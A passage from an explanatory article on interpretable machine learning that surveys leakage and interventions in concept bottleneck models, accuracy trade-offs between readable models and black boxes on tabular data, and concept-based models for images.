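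Kalampalikis and colleagues add a side channel to recover the lost accuracy, and switch it off at random during training, typically 80% of the time. The label predictor then has to rely on the concepts wherever they are enough. Accuracy returned to 92%. The side channel's values varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts, which the concepts can't separate, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can. The researchers also estimate what share of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts, and recommend keeping that share above one half.

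### Concepts from Roman law

Models that take their concept values from a pretrained vision-language model usually score how well each concept's name fits an image. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in several of these designs, in which both g and f only compute weighted sums of the image features.

Suppose two numbers, a and b, describe an image, and g scores one concept as a + b and another as a − b. Half the sum of the scores is a, and half their difference is b, so the label predictor can recover both numbers. It can then do anything that a predictor working directly from the image features could do, whatever the concepts are called.

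Tapli and colleagues confirmed this on 100 classes of everyday photographs. Models of this type stayed above 85% accuracy when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or words from an article on Roman law. When the researchers added a non-linear step to g, which prevents this simple recovery, random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to near 60%. So even the improved model got most of its accuracy from something other than meaningful concepts.

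### An audit of the bird data

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined how models reach their high scores on these photographs.

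The labels are part of the problem. Originally, one online worker marked the visible features in each photograph. Koh and colleagues reduced the 312 features to 112 and took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. A photograph can therefore be labelled with a leg colour even if a branch hides the bird's legs. The species-wide labels agree with the original marks in only about 82% of cases.

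The species-wide labels also identify the species. A model that recognises the species can predict all 112 concepts without examining the beak or the wings, and a list of 0s and 1s can then reveal the species as well as precise scores can. In Kalampalikis and colleagues' experiments, a predictor given the true CUB concepts identified the species correctly 100% of the time, presumably because the experiments used these labels.

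Saralajew and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the original marks for each photograph. The best identified 37.5% of the birds, while published models exceed 70%. A model that predicts only through the named concepts could score higher than 37.5%, because the marks contain errors and a network might detect the exact curve of a beak where the worker could only tick "curved". But the gap is large enough to question where the published models get the rest of their accuracy.

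#### Can the scores reproduce the prediction?

The first test fitted a new, simple classifier to a trained model's concept scores. If the model's predictions are much more accurate than the classifier's, the model probably uses information that the scores don't contain.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from its scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, species-wide labels | 72.6% | 69.0% |
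| Standard, labels for each photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| Embedding, species-wide labels | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Embedding, labels for each photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% |

The embedding model lost up to 15 points of accuracy. When the same type of classifier received the embeddings, it came within two points of the model's own accuracy or slightly exceeded it, so the loss was not simply due to a weak classifier. The standard model's small gaps may come from differences in training, since its label predictor receives only the scores.

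This test can detect whether predictions bypass the scores, but not whether the scores mean what they should. A standard model could pass it even if its scores contained only clues to the species.

#### How much comes from outside a small patch?

The second test restricted how much of the image the concept extractor could use. Saralajew and colleagues compared an ordinary network, which can combine information from the whole image, with networks that compute each concept score from a single small patch. They trained all the networks on species-wide concept labels and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores.

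| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting the network to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image, lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Most of the lost information therefore came from the wider image. Joint training on the species recovered some of that information, raising species accuracy to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy to 71%.

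Some of the wider information is legitimate, because a person also needs to see more than a small patch to judge a bird's shape or wing pattern. Changing the network may also have altered more than the patch size. The 43% can't be compared directly with the 37.5% from true concepts, because the two figures are based on different labels. With labels for each photograph, the patch model's scores identified only 25% of the birds.

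#### Does the score depend on the right part of the bird?

Researchers can trace each of the patch model's scores to the exact patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often that patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the right body part.

| Part named by the concept | Species-wide labels | Labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
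| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

Models trained on species-wide labels often predicted wing and tail concepts from the head, because the head is a good guide to the species and, under these labels, the species determines every concept. Labeling each photograph separately reduced the problem, although the model still rarely located tails and legs.

In the final test, which can be applied to any model, the researchers blurred the relevant part of the bird and checked whether the concept score fell more than when they blurred a random area. In the embedding model, where scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. The patch model's scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than for a random area.

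A score that barely moves when the part is blurred is not always a mistake. A birdwatcher who recognises a curlew with its head behind a reed will still say that it has a curved beak. But the birdwatcher is relying on knowledge of curlews, while a user would probably take the score as something the model found in the photograph. The result also can't show exactly what the model used instead, because blurring one part leaves many other clues to the species.

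### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who helped to develop concept embedding models, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because most real concept sets are incomplete. Nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need, as with the driving concepts that left out cyclists. A model limited to an incomplete set will be inaccurate even when the image plainly shows what is missing, so few people will want it.

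Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. R is the part of the model's internal values that an intervention leaves unchanged, and C̄<sub>i</sub> is the part that changes when someone corrects concept i. The subscript −i means "all concepts except i".

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Once the true concepts are known, R contains everything else in the image X that helps to predict the label.
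- Localisation: I(Y; C̄<sub>i</sub> | R<sub>i</sub>, Ĉ<sub>−i</sub>) ≈ I(Y; C<sub>i</sub> | C<sub>−i</sub>). What a concept adds to the prediction is in the part that a correction changes.

To encourage this, engineers can add a term to the training error that measures the label error after a program sets every concept to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under some idealised assumptions, minimising this term achieves sufficiency. There is no such proof for localisation, but a plausible reason to expect it is that the program supplies the true concept values during training, so it is simpler for f to read them there than for g to encode them again elsewhere.

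The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. An independently trained model, which should leak very little, identified 48% of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed values and the extra training term identified 73% and predicted the concepts almost as well as the independent model. It also became more accurate as a program corrected its concepts. Without the extra term, corrections did not help the hybrid model.

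Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two models trained independently from different random starting points. This suggests that the hybrid model uses the named concepts in the usual way, but it is little evidence of how the model uses the other 500 values. Many small weights can add up to a large influence, and the 25 points of extra accuracy must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts.

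A model can respond correctly to a user's concept values even when its own values explain its answers poorly. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 of an ordinary network's internal values to concepts and trained it with the extra term but no penalty for wrong concept predictions. Corrections then improved the network's answers, although its own values matched the concepts much less well than the hybrid model's did.

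### When a correction makes things worse

Users rarely check every concept, and correcting only some of them can make a right prediction wrong. The earlier rule refers a patient who has most of three symptoms, here fever, cough and rash. Suppose a patient has a fever and a cough, but the model detects a fever and a rash. It refers the patient, which is right. If a doctor then removes the rash, only one symptom is left and the model no longer refers the patient. The prediction becomes right again only when the doctor also adds the cough.

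Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study this problem, and Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

harm(S) = average label error after correcting S − average label error before any correction

A correction can provably do arbitrarily large harm even when a model satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as anyone likes. This can happen because f may have learned to combine the side channel with the extractor's typical mistakes. Correcting a mistake while leaving the side channel unchanged then gives f a combination it handles badly.

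They tested hybrid models on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Espinosa Zarlenga's training term worked as intended once every concept was correct, turning an average increase in error of 0.0198 into a decrease of 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error rose above its starting level at some point along the way. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error:

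max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

Adding the new penalty reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and barely changed species accuracy. The percentages make the harm look greater than it was because they count even tiny increases. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone, the largest increase along an order averaged 0.0054, and the new penalty cut this to 0.0004. However, an average over many photographs can hide serious harm to a few.

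#### Robots with known rules

With real photographs, researchers can't be sure which concepts are missing or which labels are wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this by generating pictures of robots, where known body parts determine which of two types each robot is. An ordinary black-box network classified 88% of them correctly. The table gives the accuracy of two concept models before and after a program corrected the concepts they were unsure about.

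| Concepts | Standard model | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| The ones in the true rule | 84.5% → 92.0% | 84.2% → 89.2% |
| Incomplete list with true labels | 77.6% → 85.7% | 85.8% → 87.6% |
| Same list, labelled by a vision model | 71.9% → 53.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.7% → 64.1% | 85.3% → 85.2% |

With the right concepts, corrections made both models outperform the black box. The incomplete list named six specific foot shapes but not the general property of pointed feet, and 40% of the test robots had feet of other shapes. With this list, none of the four designs tested outperformed the black box, even after perfect corrections. The embedding model had stored the missing information, but in a form that a classifier trained on the six familiar shapes couldn't use reliably. Allowing leakage therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use the leaked information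 well.

When software chose or labelled the concepts, perfect corrections made the standard model much less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's own concept scores to yes or no. This changed none of the concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The standard model had been relying on the exact scores, as had the label predictor that told curlews from whimbrels. The embedding model was hardly affected, partly because it was rarely unsure, so the program corrected only about 5% of the robots.

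The benefit of corrections also depends on which mistakes a user can correct. A simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly. But with either the true rule's concepts or the incomplete list, the expert's corrections gave the standard model 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, while the language model's gave it 11%. The language model was no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

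### Where the two sides agree

Saralajew and colleagues accept Espinosa Zarlenga's point that some leakage may be necessary when concepts are missing, but they object to crediting accuracy to the concepts before checking where it comes from. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can ruin interventions and wants researchers to test models on incomplete concept sets. Both regard accuracy on the final label as poor evidence that a model reasons with its concepts.

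They still differ over what to call interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that critics have not defined the word clearly enough to test their claim, and that with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage can only partially explain its predictions. The second argument confuses how fully the concepts describe the species with how fully they explain the model's prediction. A model restricted to 22 concepts can't capture everything that distinguishes 200 species, but those concepts fully account for its prediction. The hybrid model also uses a side channel, so a list of concepts faithfully explains only part of what it computed. Reporting how much the side channel contributed, as Kalampalikis and colleagues do, at least lets the user see how large the unexplained part is.

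A model could meet both conditions for benign leakage and still base its score for "curved beak" on the shape of the bird's body. A user who wants to know which part of the photograph the score depends on therefore also needs tests such as blurring the beak to see whether the score changes.

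## How much accuracy is lost on tables of data?

In the bird photographs, a network had to work out the concepts from pixels. A credit file or medical chart already lists them in named columns, such as age, income or asthma, so a model can apply rules to them directly. This removes most of the grounding problem, though a column's values can still be misleading. In one hospital dataset, a heart rate of 0 could mean either that the patient's heart rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. With tables, researchers can give a readable model and a black box the same columns and measure how much accuracy the readable one loses.

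### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

Accuracy here means AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. On one dataset, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which multiplies each column by a weight and adds the results, scored 0.77. On a second dataset, the networks scored only about 0.02 higher.

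A program that learned rules was less accurate than the networks, but it produced an alarming rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept them alive.

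The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk. The researchers knew how to fix this, for example by removing the asthma column, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers therefore decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

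The AUC figures probably overstate the loss in accuracy. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model scored better if it used the asthma pattern. Correcting the asthma weight made the model safer but could have lowered its score.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, with 14,199 patients and 46 columns, and trained an additive model:

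score = baseline + Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + Σ<sub>i,j</sub> f<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>)

Each f<sub>i</sub> is a curve for one column, and a doctor can view it as a graph. Each f<sub>ij</sub> covers a selected pair of columns. The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else contributes, the total is −0.85, a risk of about 30%.

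They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 columns of data, with nearly 200,000 patients in the training set. The table compares their AUC with that of random forests and boosted trees, which combine so many decision trees that nobody can read the whole model.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
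| Additive, single columns | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs lost almost no accuracy. It also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, and its graphs showed the same suspicious pattern for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, two cases that were not found in the first study. Doctors could delete or redraw those graphs. However, the model for returning patients had 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues explained it one patient at a time, starting with the terms that raised that patient's risk most.

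### Why a trade-off need not exist

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case that readable models need not be less accurate. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on tables with meaningful columns.

One explanation is that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls these models the Rashomon set, following an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. A model f belongs to the set if

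error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε

where f* is the most accurate model and ε is the small extra error that engineers will accept. The larger the set, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read, though there is no guarantee. As a rule of thumb, engineers can train several very different kinds of model. If all do about equally well, the set is probably large. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that there is often no excuse for continuing to use black boxes.

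Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. A program called CORELS learned this list instead:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
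4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County in Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false predictions. The list may do better in practice, because it leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

COMPAS is a weak baseline, however, because experts designed it by hand. Matching it doesn't show that a short list of rules can match the best model a computer could learn. Rudin gives broader evidence that interpretable methods predict new arrests about as well as standard machine learning methods.

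The argument depends on meaningful columns and well-prepared data. It also depends on someone having the skill and computing time to find a good simple model, which is much harder than training a black box. Finally, analysts should be free to improve the data after studying the model. When Rudin worked on predicting power failures in New York City, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset, but understanding the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly.

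Most benchmarks require everyone to use the same fixed columns, so they leave out the step in which an analyst reads the model and corrects the table. They can measure how much accuracy a readable model loses on a given table, but not how much an analyst might gain from that step.

### Four kinds of readable model

Researchers call several very different models interpretable.

| Kind | How it predicts | What a person reads |
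|---|---|---|
| Rules and decision trees | finds the conditions that the case meets | the conditions that led to the answer |
| Additive models | add up a contribution from each column or pair | a graph for each contribution |
| Kernel models | average the outcomes of similar past cases | the past cases and their weights |
| Locally linear models | fit a new weighted sum for each case | the weights for that case |

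Only the first kind uses rules to reach its answers, so a benchmark in which an additive model is as accurate as a black box is not evidence that a short list of rules would be too.

### Single trees against boosted trees

XGBoost, a standard program for tables, builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares it with a single decision tree and logistic regression on seven datasets, each split into training and test data in five ways. The comparison uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which counts rare classes as much as common ones.

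| Dataset | Rows | XGBoost | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn (customers who leave) | 10,000 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.601 |
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| Spambase (junk email) | 4,601 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| Car (ratings of cars) | 1,728 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.358 |
| Credit-g (credit risk) | 1,000 | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.701 |
| Covertype (kinds of forest) | 581,012 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.476 |
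| Gesture (phases of a gesture) | 9,873 | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.224 |

The decision tree trailed XGBoost by 0.015 on Churn, 0.028 on Adult, 0.098 on Covertype and 0.190 on Gesture. The standard deviations were at most 0.032, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance, but the largest could not. The best readable model also varied by dataset. On Credit-g, logistic regression came within 0.015 of XGBoost, while the tree was 0.071 behind.

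Elhadri and colleagues' own model, XNNTab, scored 0.634 on Gesture, almost as high as XGBoost. It is a neural network whose final step adds up internal features, and a separate program then looks for a rule to describe each feature. Among the features listed for the income data, the rules covered between 24% and 82% of the people who strongly activated the feature. They call the model fully interpretable but acknowledge that the rules are produced afterwards and are not always complete. XNNTab predicts from the network's features, not from the rules, so its high score is not evidence that rules alone would be accurate.

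### Forty tasks and a hundred terms

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compares methods more carefully, on 24 real datasets and 16 artificial ones. Krishnamoorthy chose each method's settings through further tests within the training data, so the final test data did not influence the choice. The table gives results for the real datasets. EBM is a widely used additive model, and RuleFit adds up weighted rules taken from decision trees. IAIML, Krishnamoorthy's own method, adds up weighted patterns of one or two conditions, and one version also uses formulas such as the product of two columns.

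| Model | Mean AUC | Standard deviation across datasets | Mean number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.9094 | 0.086 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 0.081 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 0.084 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 0.085 | 133 |
| IAIML, patterns only | 0.9002 | 0.081 | 140 |
| IAIML, with formulas | 0.8980 | 0.082 | 134 |

The additive model again matched the boosted trees. It had more parts than XGBoost, but a person can view them as graphs. The three compact models lost about 0.01, which means they misranked roughly one more pair of cases in a hundred. They are only relatively compact, since a reader still has to add up the weights of all the patterns that apply, whereas in the arrest list the first matching rule gives the answer.

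Results varied far more between datasets than between models, so the averages alone don't show how consistent the gap was. Over all 40 datasets, IAIML with formulas did worse than LightGBM on 26 and better on 13. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but these results are little evidence that the two perform equally well. IAIML with formulas did worse than EBM on 29 datasets and better on 9, and that difference was significant.

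The artificial datasets show what can go wrong. Suppose a patient is ill exactly when one of two test results is positive but not both. If all four combinations are equally common, half the patients with a positive first test are ill, and so are half of those with a negative one. Neither test is informative alone, but together they determine the answer. Krishnamoorthy measures this with

I(A, B; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y)

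where I is again mutual information and Y is the outcome. Here the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. A program that picks one column at a time has no reason to start with either test.

IAIML looks for such pairs of columns. When two pairs were hidden among 100 columns, the version with formulas scored 0.960, compared with 0.881 for XGBoost. But on a task based on remainders after division, the same version scored only 0.710 because none of its formulas fitted that relationship, while the version that uses only patterns scored 0.997. On a task that depended on groups of three columns, all six models scored close to chance. A readable model can therefore beat a black box if its form suits the data, but can do badly otherwise.

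### The price of a shorter tree

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares only readable models, but on many more datasets. It tests nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 datasets and seven methods for predicting yes-or-no answers on 79. Up to 50 combinations of settings were tried for each method, and ordinary decision trees were limited to six levels.

For predicting numbers, the measure was R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. EBM ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Decision trees and simple weighted sums were in the lowest group. For predicting yes-or-no answers, the measure was F1. EBM had a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

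In the same study, GOSDT, a program that searches for the best small tree, took about 100 times as long to train as the ordinary method, which chooses one split at a time. Its trees had far fewer branches but were slightly less accurate. The extra time is often acceptable, since every method had to finish its final training within five minutes, and CORELS found the best list of rules for predicting arrests in under a minute.

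Some compact models are quick to produce. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, choosing settings took 7 seconds for IAIML with patterns only, 8 for XGBoost and 126 for RuleFit, which must build a set of trees before extracting rules.

### A stronger opponent

Since 2022, tabular foundation models have raised the accuracy that black boxes can reach on tables. Researchers train these networks in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. An engineer then gives the network a new table, in which only some rows have known outcomes, and it predicts the missing ones without further training.

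*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares one of these models, TabICLv2, with many others on four benchmark collections. The table gives average accuracy, with the number of datasets in brackets.

| Model | CC-18 (69) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
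| TICL³ (locally linear) | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| EBM (additive) | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

These models' accuracy varied across datasets, with standard deviations of 9 to 21 percentage points. EBM was within a point of CatBoost on three collections and two points behind on TALENT, but it was 1.4 to 5.1 points behind TabICLv2. A readable model that seemed to lose no accuracy a few years ago can be measurably less accurate than a newer, better black box.

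The gap was wider when the models predicted numbers. On 119 datasets, the typical error, as a fraction of the outcome's standard deviation, was 0.479 for TabICLv2, 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.601 for EBM. The classification tests used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, so those results may not hold for large tables. The comparison also did not include a short rule list or a single decision tree.

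#### Readable at the last step

Eisenberg and colleagues' model, TICL³, recovers most of the lost accuracy by using TabICLv2. It first fits one weighted sum to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, it finds the 400 training rows whose TabICLv2 representations are most similar to that of the new case, then fits a second weighted sum to correct the first one's errors on those rows. The two sums together give the prediction.

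The resulting weights exactly explain the final score, but not how the network chose the 400 rows. A column with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction by changing which rows the network selects. On ten datasets, the shared sum alone was right 76% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 90%. Much of the accuracy therefore depends on a step the weights don't explain.

Kernel models have a similar limit. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last layer of TabICL, an earlier foundation model, with a weighted average of known outcomes:

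prediction = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>

Here y<sub>i</sub> is the outcome in training row i, and w<sub>i</sub> is larger for rows that the network represents as more similar to the new case. On 55 datasets, three versions were right 82.8% to 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for TabICL at its best.

But each prediction used the equivalent of 12% to 29% of the training rows. In a table of 10,000 patients, a doctor would have to examine at least 1,200 past cases to check one prediction. When Miftachov and colleagues limited the model to the five most similar rows, few enough for a person to read, accuracy fell to 81.3%. Even then, the doctor would see which patients the network treated as similar but not why it did.

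### When the loss is small and when it is large

Readable models lose little accuracy when the outcome is hard to predict. Krishnamoorthy's hardest real datasets included records of repeat arrests, credit card defaults and responses to bank marketing. Much of what decides these outcomes is probably missing from the table, so a complex model can't predict them much better than a simple one. That may be why three rules could match COMPAS.

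The loss can also be small when one column strongly predicts the answer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that all the methods for predicting numbers did about equally well in that situation, but this shows only that simple readable models were about as accurate as more complicated readable ones.

Small datasets favour simple models too, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the data. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, 303 heart patients and 768 people tested for diabetes, the better version of IAIML beat all the other methods by 0.005 to 0.01 AUC. Choosing the better of two versions after the test gives IAIML a slight advantage, so the safer conclusion is that it lost no accuracy.

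Limiting a model's size can reduce accuracy more when there is more data. Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but fell behind on larger ones, where its formulas stayed short. More training time did not help, so the method probably penalised length too heavily to capture finer patterns. Boosted trees also had enough data in Covertype, which has more than half a million rows, to learn distinctions that a single tree missed.

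Rules have particular difficulty with quantities that change gradually, such as age, because they have to divide them into ranges, such as 76 to 79, and treat everyone within a range alike. When Caruana and colleagues gave their additive model ranges chosen by medical experts instead of exact values, its AUC for predicting pneumonia deaths fell by about 0.01. The loss can be larger when many columns contain such quantities, as the 32 numerical columns in the Gesture data do. These columns are also less like ready-made concepts than "asthma" is, so they don't meet the conditions of Rudin's argument.

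These patterns are only a rough guide. For yes-or-no predictions, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found no property of a dataset that reliably predicted which readable method would do best, so engineers have to train several models on their own table and compare them with a strong black box. Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

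## How much accuracy is lost on images, games and puzzles?

Photographs and video games don't come with named columns, so a model has to find its own concepts. The driving example shows how this can go wrong:

- Its vocabulary may lack a concept it needs, such as "cyclist".
- Its network may miss a pedestrian who is in the image.
- A program that has to learn the rule may run out of time or examples before it finds the right one.

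A network that goes straight from pixels to a decision doesn't have to name anything or settle on one rule. Comparing its accuracy with that of a model that must do both shows how much these requirements reduce accuracy.

### Photographs and discovered concepts

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) finds concepts for images without needing a person to supply them. It starts with a pretrained image network, which it leaves unchanged. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the first one's internal numbers down into 8,192 visual patterns, only a few of which are active in any part of an image. These patterns are the candidate concepts, and they have no names yet. The researchers also train a small black-box classifier on the same image network, and its accuracy is the standard to match.

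A program then picks concepts one at a time:

1. It reproduces the black box's outputs as closely as it can with weighted sums of the concepts chosen so far.
2. It takes the images with the largest remaining errors and finds the areas that influenced the black box but not the current concepts.
3. From the concepts that are active in those areas, it adds the one with the highest score.

The score for concept j is

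‖c<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>R‖ / ‖c<sub>j</sub>‖

where c<sub>j</sub> lists the concept's values on all the images and R is the table of remaining errors. The top line is large when the concept is active on images that have similar errors. The bottom line stops a concept from winning just because its values are large.

The finished model predicts the class from a weighted sum of the chosen concepts. The table compares its accuracy with the black box's, in percentage points. Accuracy is averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

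| Images | Concepts | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 everyday classes) | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 37 | −1.8 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 |

The average loss was 0.4 points. Most of the accuracy came from the first few concepts. On Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20, the model needed 27 concepts or fewer to reach 90% of its own final accuracy. On skin lesions, it needed 135 concepts to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%. On Machines-15, the model was 0.6 points less accurate than the black box with 89 concepts and 0.3 points more accurate with 110, and its lead was the same with 143.

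A single prediction can use fewer concepts, because the model can stop adding them once it is confident enough. The model needed only two concepts to recognise one picture of a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to recognise a difficult picture of a polar bear with 95% confidence.

These results measure the accuracy lost by passing information through concepts when both models use the same image network. They don't show how far the concept model is behind the best network engineers could train end to end on skin lesions or flowers.

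The concept values are also strengths rather than yes-or-no answers, which makes leakage possible. When Stammer and colleagues used yes-or-no values instead, the average accuracy loss rose to 0.9 points and the average number of concepts rose from 145 to 200. On skin lesions, the loss was 4.6 points.

Another AI program names the concepts only at the end, so the accuracy does not depend on whether the names are right. The program named one concept after a fuel nozzle, but that concept also responded to what were probably chainsaw handles. High accuracy on the final label is little evidence that a concept responds to what its name describes, as Saralajew and colleagues found with the bird photographs.

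### Concepts for separate objects

Most concept models for photographs compute one set of values for the whole image, which makes it hard to tell one dog from two. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) adds a detector that cuts out individual objects. The model computes concept values for each cut-out as well as for the whole image, combines them, and predicts the class from a weighted sum.

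They tested it on COCOLogic, a set of photographs sorted into ten classes by logical rules. One class, for example, requires exactly two of the categories cat, dog and bird.

| Concepts from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 58.8% |
| Whole image, with more concepts active | 60.0% |
| Whole image and objects, general-purpose detector | 62.4% |
| Whole image and objects, detector trained on these kinds of object | 68.8% |

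Describing objects separately helped much more than using more concepts. Accuracy rose from 67.8% with one object per image to 68.8% with up to three, but fell to 65.4% with up to ten, probably because the extra cut-outs of objects included duplicates and false detections. When the task was only to list the kinds of object in a photograph, more cut-outs usually improved the results.

Steinmann and colleagues did not test an unrestricted network, so we can't tell how much accuracy their best model still loses. Some of its errors may come from the final step, which is a single weighted sum with a cut-off. One class contains images with a dog or a car but not both. The weighted sum can't express this rule, because if either object alone pushes the sum over the cut-off, both together normally will too.

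### Letting a program find the rule

A rule can express "but not both", but a person or program has to find it. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) divide this work between a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, and a search program. Given a few images that follow a hidden rule and a few that don't, the system has to decide whether new images follow the rule.

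1. The vision-language model proposes names for objects, properties and actions that seem relevant to the examples.
2. It lists which of these appear in each image, such as a birthday cake and colourful candles.
3. The search program spends up to ten seconds combining the names into rules with "and", "or", "not" and counting. It keeps the rule that sorts the most examples correctly, and breaks ties in favour of the more probable rule.

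A rule is more probable if it uses names that are typical of the positive examples. Each name's weight is proportional to

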